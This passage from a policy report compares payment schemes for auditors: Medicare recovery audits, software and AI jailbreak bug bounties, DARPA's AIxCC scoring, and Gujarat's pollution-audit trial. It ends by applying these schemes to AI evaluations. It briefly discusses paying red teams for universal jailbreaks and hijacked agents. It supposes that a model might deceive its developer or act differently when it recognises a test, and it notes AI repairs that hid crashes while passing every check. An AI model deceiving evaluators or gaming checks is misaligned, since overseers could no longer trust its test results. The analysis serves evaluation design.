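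Compliance also cost hospitals between $178 and $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a single jump in administrative costs in 2011. Some hospitals bought software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's rules while the patient is still in the emergency department, which may explain why admissions did not recover when the auditors eased off.

These savings would not be worthwhile if hospitals had turned away people who needed care. To test for this, Shi used a 2013 rule that protected a stay from these audits if it spanned two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. A patient who arrived at 11 p.m. reached the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrived at 1 a.m. needed 47. Hospitals therefore faced a higher risk of an audit for patients who arrived just after midnight.

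In Florida, the rule made hospitals 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit these later arrivals. Among patients of moderate severity, the drop was about 5 points, or a quarter. Even these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

This is good evidence that the audits mainly prevented admissions of little value, but it does not show that hospitals could safely have sent the patients home. Nearly all the patients they stopped admitting stayed in the hospital for observation instead. The Florida records also omit deaths. Shi found no rise in deaths among emergency patients in Medicare's own data, but considers that result only suggestive.

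The study also does not compare ways of paying auditors. Auditors on both sides of each border were paid a contingent fee, so the results measure the effect of more auditing, and a flat fee might have led to the same reviews. The contingent fee probably encouraged auditors to review more claims, since they earned nothing without reviews. Shi mentions a lower negotiated rate as one of several possible reasons some auditors reviewed less than others.

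### Deterrence that earns no fee

The auditors earned nothing from the $1.85 million in avoided spending. They also lost future income, because a hospital that stops making unnecessary admissions has fewer improper payments for them to recover.

In the model of auditors paid for catching unsafe companies, companies were eventually deterred and the auditors had nothing left to catch. Medicare's auditors kept their income for longer because they could review claims up to three years old, which hospitals could no longer change. Hospitals also cut admissions by only a few per cent, so many doubtful claims remained.

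CMS now pays for deterrence indirectly. It raises the fee by 1.5 percentage points for claims less than six months old and by 1 point for those between six months and a year old, because it believes that reviews of recent claims do most to change how hospitals behave. On a $10,000 recovery at a base rate of 13%, the larger bonus adds $150 to a $1,300 fee. The auditor still earns nothing for errors that its work prevents, because the bonus applies only to errors it finds.

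To pay for prevention directly, CMS would have to estimate which claims hospitals would have submitted without the audits. Shi estimated this using nine years of claims and chance geographic variation, but CMS can't do the same under a contract that it has to settle every month.

CMS could at least have counted deterrence when judging the programme. According to Shi, policymakers assessed its cost-effectiveness using only the recovered payments, which on her figures left out most of the benefit.

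### AI failures have no refund and no appeal court

A percentage fee works only when an error has a dollar value. If an auditor shows that Medicare overpaid by $10,000, that amount measures the harm and determines the fee. But if a red team shows that a model will help a user hide evidence of fraud, no money is recovered. The buyer has to set a price for the flaw, as software companies do when they pay for reports of security flaws, and the evaluator will search for the kinds of flaws that pay best.

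The fee also requires someone to settle disputes. Medicare has written rules on what it covers, and judges who can apply them when a hospital and an auditor disagree. No such rules exist for most AI failures, and a developer that rejects a finding usually has the last word. Even within Medicare, this payment method does not work everywhere. CMS reports that auditing firms did not find it worthwhile to audit Medicare's private insurance plans, partly because the plans had unlimited time to appeal.

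A buyer of AI evaluations could still copy Medicare's delayed fee by holding back part of the payment until a second team has reproduced the finding and the developer has had a fixed period to challenge it. If the contract also penalises reversed findings, it should state in advance whether the reversal rate is a share of all findings or only of those the developer disputes. In Medicare's 2013 figures, the rate was about 9% of all findings but about 30% of disputed ones.

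A buyer also cannot learn how often a system fails by paying for findings. US law forbids recovery auditors from selecting claims at random except to estimate an error rate, so they pursue the claims most likely to be wrong. CMS pays other reviewers to check random samples and estimate how much of Medicare's spending is improper. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a similar division of work, with strong incentives for the search and a fixed payment for the measurement. An AI developer could likewise pay one team for each jailbreak it finds and pay another a flat fee to measure how often the model gives dangerous answers in a random sample of ordinary use.

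## Bug bounties and AI red-teaming contests: payment per finding

Software companies have run bug bounties for years, so there is evidence on how people respond to payment per finding. AI developers now use bounties to look for safety flaws. A company that pays for flaws has to set its own prices, whereas Medicare's recovery auditors earn a percentage of the money they recover.

### From report to reward

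Every bounty has a scope, which sets out the products and kinds of flaw that can earn a reward. Within the scope, severity tiers set higher rewards for flaws that could do more damage. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which a published table gives the maximum reward for each tier and type of flaw. Google's reviewers then adjust the amount for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

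Security engineers triage each report by checking whether the flaw is real and in scope, how severe it is, and whether someone has already reported it. Most reports to Google do not lead to a confirmed bug.

Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so anyone else who finds it goes unpaid. The rule stops people from collecting twice for one discovery, but it also encourages them to report quickly and investigate later.

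### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI's public safety bounty covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns. Anthropic has concentrated on universal jailbreaks. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for one and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. The maximum rose to $25,000 in the next round, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

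A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares the terms on offer in 2026:

| Programme | What earned the top reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological risks | A universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards on all five test questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | A new jailbreak that drew detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions | up to $35,000 |
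| Google, AI products | A harmful action by an AI system, or a leak of a user's sensitive data, in one of Google's most important products | up to $20,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted only approved researchers to the two jailbreak programmes and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

These rewards are modest for the skill they require. A specialist who could charge $10,000 for two weeks of ordinary work would need a 40% chance of winning a $25,000 bounty to expect the same pay for the same time. People who enjoy the challenge or want the reputation may take part at lower odds, but a developer can't count on them to spend months on a difficult attack.

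Pricing findings is also harder than in ordinary software security. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has proposed a scale and invited researchers to submit, through the bounty host HackerOne, jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that could help with cyber-attacks. Until developers and researchers agree on a scale, researchers have to submit a finding before they know what the developer will think it is worth.

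### How rewards direct the search

In July 2024, Google raised the top rewards in its main bounty by up to 200%, the first substantial change since 2013. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, counting only distinct flaws that Google classified as vulnerabilities. The monthly number rose by about 13, or 37%, but the statistical tests did not establish that the higher rewards caused this. The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws, which were reported more often after the rewards for them increased.

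Some of the extra flaws came from experienced participants who switched to more valuable targets. Others came from newcomers, including a few very productive ones attracted by the increase, though it did not attract more newcomers overall. Paying more for hard cases worked better here than in the UK Work Programme, perhaps because the increase was so large and experts anywhere in the world could respond to it.

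One company's bounty programme may gain reports at the expense of others. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined 35 bounties on HackerOne and found that each newly launched programme drew reports away from existing ones, especially if the new programme paid well. Google was the only large company to raise its rewards during the period Wang and colleagues studied, so its increase might have achieved less if competitors had matched it.

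Researchers also depend on the judgement of reviewers. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) analysed 9,942 published reports from 316 programmes. Nearly identical reports sometimes received different outcomes, and researchers with better reputations did slightly better. The study describes this evidence as preliminary. Still, inconsistent decisions would weaken any bounty, because people will not spend weeks on a difficult flaw if they doubt they will be paid.

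### curl: more reports than reviewers could handle

curl is a free program for transferring data, and billions of devices contain it. In April 2019 the project began to offer rewards for security flaws, with money from the Internet Bug Bounty. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities at a cost of just over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each, according to Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still helps to lead it. That was a low price for flaws in such widely used software.

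The problem with curl's bug bounty was invalid reports. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in plausible text that AI models had made up. Such a report cost almost nothing to produce, and with an average reward of $1,150, even a 1% chance of success was worth about $11 to the sender. But several members of curl's seven-person security team might spend hours or days assessing it, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

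The severity tiers gave people a reason to exaggerate, and LWN, a news site about open-source software, quotes Stenberg as saying that "every report is labeled critical". He tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. A form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He rejected an entry fee because international payments would create more work and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

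The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". At the same time, curl moved reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub.

Reports became less frequent at first, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. In March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub lacked features it needed. But by April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had also recovered to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. The number of reports kept growing, and for several days in October about ten arrived each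 day, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

These events are mixed evidence against cash rewards, though they are often used as a warning. The worst reports disappeared after the rewards ended, but AI tools were improving quickly in the same months, which could explain the change. Removing the money also didn't keep the number of reports down. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for flaws but had no comparable rise in reports during the last year of the bounty, according to HackerOne's figures. Money probably attracted some of the false reports, but the larger problem was that AI had made reports far easier to write than to check.

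The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. From 26 October, they moved flaws of low and medium severity to a public list, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

### More flaws found than fixed

curl was not alone. In slides for a talk in October, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, listed more than 25 projects with the same overload, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python. Duplicates had become common because many people were running the same tools on the same code. Fixes had also increased: in spring 2026, Google's Chrome browser fixed 127 security flaws, up from 30, and Firefox fixed 271.

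The slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before any repairs.

Better reports do not remove this bottleneck. By October the false reports had practically gone, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), and curl's difficulty was "high volume, high quality". On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that uses AI to check open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

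| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but a bounty for vulnerabilities would have paid for only five. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the problems were still not fixed. Many reports included a suggested fix, but the maintainers usually had to write their own.

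Finding a flaw does not make users safer until someone repairs it, and they may be worse off if an attacker learns about it. A buyer who pays for each finding may therefore be adding to a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

### A scoring rule that pays for repairs

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, tried to reward repairs and discourage careless reports in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). In the 2025 final, seven teams' AI systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in 53 software projects without human help. Unlike the jailbreak bounties, in which people red-team AI, the contest tested ordinary software. The prizes for the top three scores were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) by Trail of Bits, one of the finalists.

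The scoring rule in an earlier DARPA contest was badly flawed. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), one competitor simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have finished third.

AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points available for each challenge in the 2025 final:

- 2 for a proof, meaning an input that reliably makes the program crash
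- 6 for a repair that removes the flaw and leaves the program working
- 1 for correctly judging whether a supplied flaw report is valid
- for linking a proof to the repair that fixes it, half the points for the two together, or a deduction of that amount if the link is wrong

A team that immediately submitted a proof, a repair and a correct link could earn 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, six times as much as for the proof alone. A team that has found a flaw therefore usually does better to finish the repair before looking for another, whereas under an ordinary bounty it does best to move straight on to the next flaw.

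**Accuracy.** The organisers multiplied each team's points on a challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Suppose a team has five accurate submissions worth 20 points and then submits repairs that leave the flaws in place:

| Failed repairs | Accurate share (r) | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.999 | 20.0 |
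| 5 | 50% | 0.938 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.802 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.590 | 11.8 |

The first failure deducts about 0.02 points, while a success could add 6, so a team with a clean record should submit a repair even if it has only a 1% chance of working. After ten failures, another one deducts about 0.5 points, so a repair needs at least an 8% chance of working to be worth submitting. Under this rule, a team can gain from some guessing but not from mass submission.

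However, the multiplier applies to each challenge separately, so a team with no points on a challenge loses nothing by guessing. If it submits 21 repairs and one works, it still earns about 1 point. The organisers admitted that they could not rule out loopholes, and said that exploiting the scoring without addressing flaws was against the spirit of the contest.

Proofs and repairs lost value steadily, falling to half their starting value by the deadline. A working repair earned 6 points at the start, so one with a 70% chance of working was worth 4.2 points on average. A quarter of the way through, a working repair earned 5.25 points, so waiting until then to run more tests was worthwhile only if they would raise the chance above 80%.

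*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the teams' code and found that they had responded to these terms. All seven submitted proofs as soon as they had them, because a duplicate proof did not count as inaccurate. They were more careful with repairs, because a duplicate repair did count. Four teams calculated the smallest set of repairs that would cover every crash they knew about. Three teams also wrote repairs for flaws they had not managed to prove and delayed submitting them, one until 30 minutes before the deadline.

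**Repair quality.** A repair had to stop every crash that any team had found for the same flaw, so a team that blocked only its own crash could fail because of a rival's. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that teams could use their proofs this way to lower competitors' accuracy. This gave every team a reason to fix the underlying cause.

The accuracy rule decided second place. Only 32% of Theori's repairs were accurate, and the team lost 16.3 points in penalties. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so without the penalties it would have placed second and received $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, mainly because its system kept running while others broke down. Prizes depended on rank, so most of that lead did not increase its prize.

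Even this rule could not fully measure whether a repair was good. Zhang and colleagues ran two AI repair tools on the contest's flaws, and experts judged that between 38% and 46% of the repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The contest teams also found 25 previously unknown flaws in real software but repaired only 12 of them.

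An AI developer could easily reuse the accuracy multiplier in a jailbreak bounty. Outsiders cannot retrain the developer's models or change its filters, so it could not pay them for repairs. It could instead test each of its own fixes against every version of the jailbreak that participants had submitted, and pay part of the reward to anyone whose version still worked.

### What bounties do well

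A bounty can draw on far more people than any evaluator employs. In 2023 Google paid bounties to 632 people from 68 countries. They bring different skills and habits, and *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* found that discoveries increased more than proportionally with the number of people searching. A company can also find talented researchers it would never have thought to hire.

The buyer does not need to trust the people who submit flaws, because it can check each flaw itself. A working jailbreak shows that the safeguard can fail, whatever the submitter's motives or qualifications. Payment per finding is therefore much safer for individual flaws than for a verdict on the whole system, which the buyer cannot check so easily.

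### Why an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety

In July 2026, while curl was refusing reports, its maintainers received only about one. Stenberg reports that on 14 October they released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including one of the worst in years. Many of those flaws were probably already in the code in July, so the lack of reports that month reflected only curl's refusal to accept them.

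Most bounties see little activity, for less obvious reasons. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* found that OpenAI's public safety bounty had paid only six rewards, and that the recent average was $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but also suggests that few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish the reports it rejects.

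When a bounty produces no findings, the strength of that evidence depends on how many people made a serious attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, and each serious participant has a 2% chance of finding it if it exists. If 50 people try independently and nobody succeeds, the chance that the jailbreak exists falls to about 27%. If only five people try, it falls to about 47%, so the bounty provides very little evidence. The evidence is also weaker if everyone tries the same few attacks.

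To cite an unclaimed bounty in a safety report, a developer would have to say how many people took part, how long they spent and which version of the model they attacked. Participants who find nothing have no reason to supply this information, so the developer might have to pay them a small flat fee for a record of their attempts.

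## Environmental auditors in Gujarat: payment for accuracy

Bug hunters and Medicare's recovery auditors earn money only when they find something wrong. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat instead paid auditors more when their pollution readings matched an independent measurement, whether the readings were high or low. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The researchers ran the trial in 2009 and 2010 with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. It covered 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

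### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants

In 1995, farmers sued the Gujarat government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have independent audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the trial. An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its air emissions and wastewater, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the state pollution control board.

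The plant chose the auditor and paid it. Some rules were meant to limit abuse. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed false reports. But an auditor that reported violations risked losing its clients, and one that skipped the measurements could charge less. Plants paid an average of about INR 24,000 ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about INR 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

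Near the end of the trial, engineering colleges repeated some of the readings at plants that were still under this system. For suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found 19%.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to protect polluters would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. Auditors probably invented many of the readings for clean and dirty plants alike.

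Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limit, compared with about 84% of the readings auditors had reported. On this measure, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The board did not believe the reports, so it gave them little more than a formal review. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits, partly because the board did nothing with the results. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to act on the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

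### Four changes to the system

The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of INR 45,000 per plant from a central pool that the researchers had raised, which covered the typical cost of a real audit and left a small profit.
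- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

The colleges were experienced at this work but never competed for it, because the rules assigned them to a different class of plants. Auditors knew each visit had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which visits the colleges would repeat.

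Duflo and colleagues argue that these changes depended on one another. Auditors could have taken a higher fee and kept inventing readings if nobody had checked their work. Back-checks would have had little effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next contract. Random assignment would not have produced real measurements if the fee had been too low to pay for laboratory tests.

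### How the accuracy score worked

For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. This put different pollutants on a common scale. The rest of the calculation was simple averaging:

- error for one pollutant = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation
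- water score = average error for six water pollutants
- air score = average error for three air pollutants
- overall score = (water score + air score) ÷ 2

A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. A score of −0.3 meant that they were too low by 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers then ranked the auditors by accuracy and paid them as follows:

| Auditor's rank | Fee per audit |
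|---|---|
| Least accurate quarter | INR 35,000 |
| Next quarter | INR 40,000 |
| Most accurate half | INR 52,500 |

Accuracy pay in the second year did not raise the average cost of an audit, which was still INR 45,000. The researchers had first shown auditors how the formula worked by applying it to each auditor's readings from the first year.

### More truthful reports

By the end of the second year, auditors under the new system were much less likely to report false compliance:

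| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The difference fell by about 80%. The auditors' readings had been 0.30 standard deviations too low on average under the old system, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that error.

Both results measure bias, so if an auditor wrongly passes one reading and wrongly fails another, the two mistakes cancel out. Individual readings under the new system may therefore have been wrong more often than the 5.4-point difference suggests. Auditors probably also kept inventing some readings. For suspended particulate matter, they still put 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

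Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports for the two groups of plants. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

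The same firms reported the truth more often where someone other than the plant had chosen them and might check their readings. The comparison also rules out that auditors improved simply because the higher fee gave them more money for staff and equipment, since those resources would have improved their work at both groups of plants.

However, this comparison is stronger evidence of what auditors reported than of how accurate they were. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the back-checks, they found an improvement under the new system, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

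### Less pollution from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. A fall of that proportion would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

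Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system also added to the estimated fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

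Mainly the worst plants improved, probably because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if an auditor reported their emissions honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where it emitted more than ten times the limit.

The researchers also tested extra government inspections in a parallel trial. Their report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results. Inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice, and the board cited those plants for more violations, but the plants' pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that several more steps were still needed after an inspection before a plant could be penalized.

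The reform appears to have been worth its cost, though the estimates are rough. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They warn that the benefit estimate may not apply to Gujarat and that the cost estimate is incomplete.

### How much accuracy pay contributed

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from any one change, because every plant in the new system received the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. But payment for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so they could look for a further effect at that point.

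Under the old system, reported pollution stayed roughly constant for two years. Under the new system, it was higher from the start and then declined during the first year, perhaps partly because plants were polluting less. At the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This jump would be expected if accuracy pay made auditors more willing to report high readings.

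Factors other than the bonus could also explain the jump. The auditors had just learned how accurate their first-year readings were, and this feedback alone might have changed their behaviour. The researchers also reassigned auditors to plants at the start of the second year, and the number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27. If auditors became more lenient as they got to know a plant, reassignment could have reversed that. The jump is also in reported pollution and doesn't directly measure accuracy, because the colleges did not back-check plants under the old system until the end of the second year.

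The accuracy bonus alone also looks too small to have persuaded a dishonest auditor to take real measurements. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking them cost an auditor about INR 26,000 in travel and laboratory charges. An auditor that invented them would have saved that amount and lost at most INR 17,500, the difference between the highest and lowest fees. Auditors probably also worried about losing their place in the programme or their licence. The board had received only a summary of the first-year scores, without enough detail to punish individual auditors, but the auditors may not have known this.

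The trial provides strong evidence for the whole package but only suggestive evidence for the bonus, so a buyer should not expect the same results from accuracy pay alone.

### Weaknesses in the score

**Errors could cancel.** The formula, as Duflo and colleagues give it, keeps the sign of each error, so a reading that is too high can offset one that is too low. Suppose an auditor is exactly right about seven of the nine pollutants and invents the other two readings:

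| | Oxygen demand (mg/l) | Sulphur dioxide (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 30 | 40 |
| Back-check | 131 | 8 |
| Auditor's report | 29 | 35 |
| Standard deviation | 203 | 108 |
| Error | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Contribution to water or air score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

This example uses real limits and standard deviations but invented readings. The auditor has reported a serious violation as compliance, yet its overall score is almost exactly zero. Its inflated figure for sulphur dioxide is still within the limit, so it did not have to report a false violation. Auditors who always report a figure just below the limit would tend to understate high readings and overstate low ones.

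In practice the errors did not cancel completely, because auditors' readings under the old system were too low on average. A buyer can prevent cancelling by averaging the sizes of the errors and ignoring their signs, which would give a score of 0.08 instead of zero in the example. A large error at a very dirty plant would still count for more than a small error that hides a violation, so the buyer might also want to penalise each wrong pass or fail.

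Pay depended on how auditors ranked against each other on accuracy, so a quarter of them would receive the lowest fee however accurate they all became. If every auditor had been nearly perfect, tiny differences would have determined who received INR 52,500 and who received INR 35,000. If they had all agreed to underreport by the same amount, half would still have received the highest fee. Fixed accuracy targets would avoid both problems, but the buyer could no longer predict its total costs.

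**Each score depended on few checks.** In the second year, 164 plants under the new system submitted audits, which implies about 490 visits and 100 back-checks. That is an average of fewer than four back-checked visits for each of the 27 audit firms. Pollution also varies from day to day, and back-checks typically took place ten days after the audit. Luck must have affected some of the rankings, especially for small firms.

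**Plants knew in advance when auditors were coming.** A plant could therefore run its pollution controls properly on the day and switch them off before an unannounced back-check. An honest auditor would then appear to have reported too little pollution and might have lost part of its fee. Duflo and colleagues expect that plants did this more under the new system, where they could not rely on a friendly auditor. If so, the trial understates how much more honest the auditors became. This tactic would not explain why so many readings under the old system were just below the limit.

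**The accuracy score covered only part of the auditors' job.** They also described each plant's pollution controls and recommended improvements. Paying for accuracy gave them no reason to do this work well, and Duflo and colleagues do not report whether the recommendations got better or worse. If auditors neglected this work, that would be the kind of distortion Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

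### What the regulator adopted

The researchers recommended that the board adopt random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks. They did not recommend accuracy pay. The board's leaders approved the three changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, so the reform did not begin until 2015.

The board introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that took part in the trial. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

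Gujarat kept the parts of the reform that made auditors more independent but left out the back-checks that could show whether they were telling the truth. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported that the new guidelines required a second check of auditors' work. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were reviewing the auditors' reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented back-checks.

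Some later evidence suggests the audits still had problems. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* notes that some air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or continuous monitoring equipment. Only six reports calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The review does not replicate the trial, because it included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants Duflo and colleagues studied. CAG does not say whether the mismatched readings were too low.

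Other states were slow to follow. Odisha's pollution board issued an order under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself (OSPCB, 2017). But 3ie reports that by 2019 neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh had changed its system in practice.

In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. The provisions on assignment, fees and conduct do not include back-checks or pay for accuracy. The rules also mention audits assigned by a plant's owner, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors themselves. The article points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest when a company pays its auditor.

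Evidence from Italy supports random assignment in audits of town finances. In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint their towns' auditors and began to assign them at random. Because the change reached towns at different times, Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns before and after it. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was strongest where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors, and it was larger where the auditors had more expertise. Random assignment may therefore do less good if it replaces an expert friendly to the mayor with an independent auditor who knows less.

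### Which AI evaluations a second team can repeat

Back-checks would be easiest to apply to automated tests of AI systems. In some ways they would work better than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions could change before the second visit. A developer can keep a fixed copy of a model, so a second team can test the same system with the same software and computing budget.

Chance would still affect the back-check results. Suppose an evaluator correctly reports that a model gives dangerous answers to 3% of prompts of a certain kind. A back-check using 200 new prompts could easily find a rate between 1% and 5%. A contract that cut the fee for a difference of one percentage point would mostly punish bad luck, so the buyer would need a larger back-check or a wider margin.

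A failed search is harder to check, because a second red team that also finds no universal jailbreak may have missed the same attack as the first. The buyer could learn more by planting faults and seeing whether the teams find them.

Two laboratories that measure the same wastewater should get similar readings, but some judgements about AI may have no agreed true value to check against. One evaluator might conclude that a model would deceive its developer given the opportunity, while another, using different scenarios, concludes that it would not. More testing might not settle the disagreement, particularly if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the first evaluator's fee depended on agreeing with the second, it would have a reason to predict the second's opinion and leave out an unusual concern, even a correct one.

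Accuracy pay therefore suits the parts of an evaluation that have a checkable answer, such as a failure rate on an agreed set of prompts. A flat fee is safer for judgements about hidden tendencies. If the same team does both, the accuracy bonus should be small enough that the team does not neglect the unchecked work.

Random assignment would also be hard to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same standard measurements, while AI evaluators are few and specialised. An evaluator that is good at measuring cyber-attack skills may have nobody who can assess biological risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, which would suit AI developers with complicated internal systems. A buyer could also choose at random among the evaluators qualified for a given test, though some tests may have only one or two.

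## Developers hiring their own evaluators, and the alternatives

Until Gujarat's reform, factories there chose and paid their own auditors and could replace them. AI developers have the same powers over most of their evaluators, though OpenAI never makes an assessor's pay depend on the results, which would be the crudest use of those powers. Excerpts from its contracts, which OpenAI published in November 2025, show that it controls much besides the fee.

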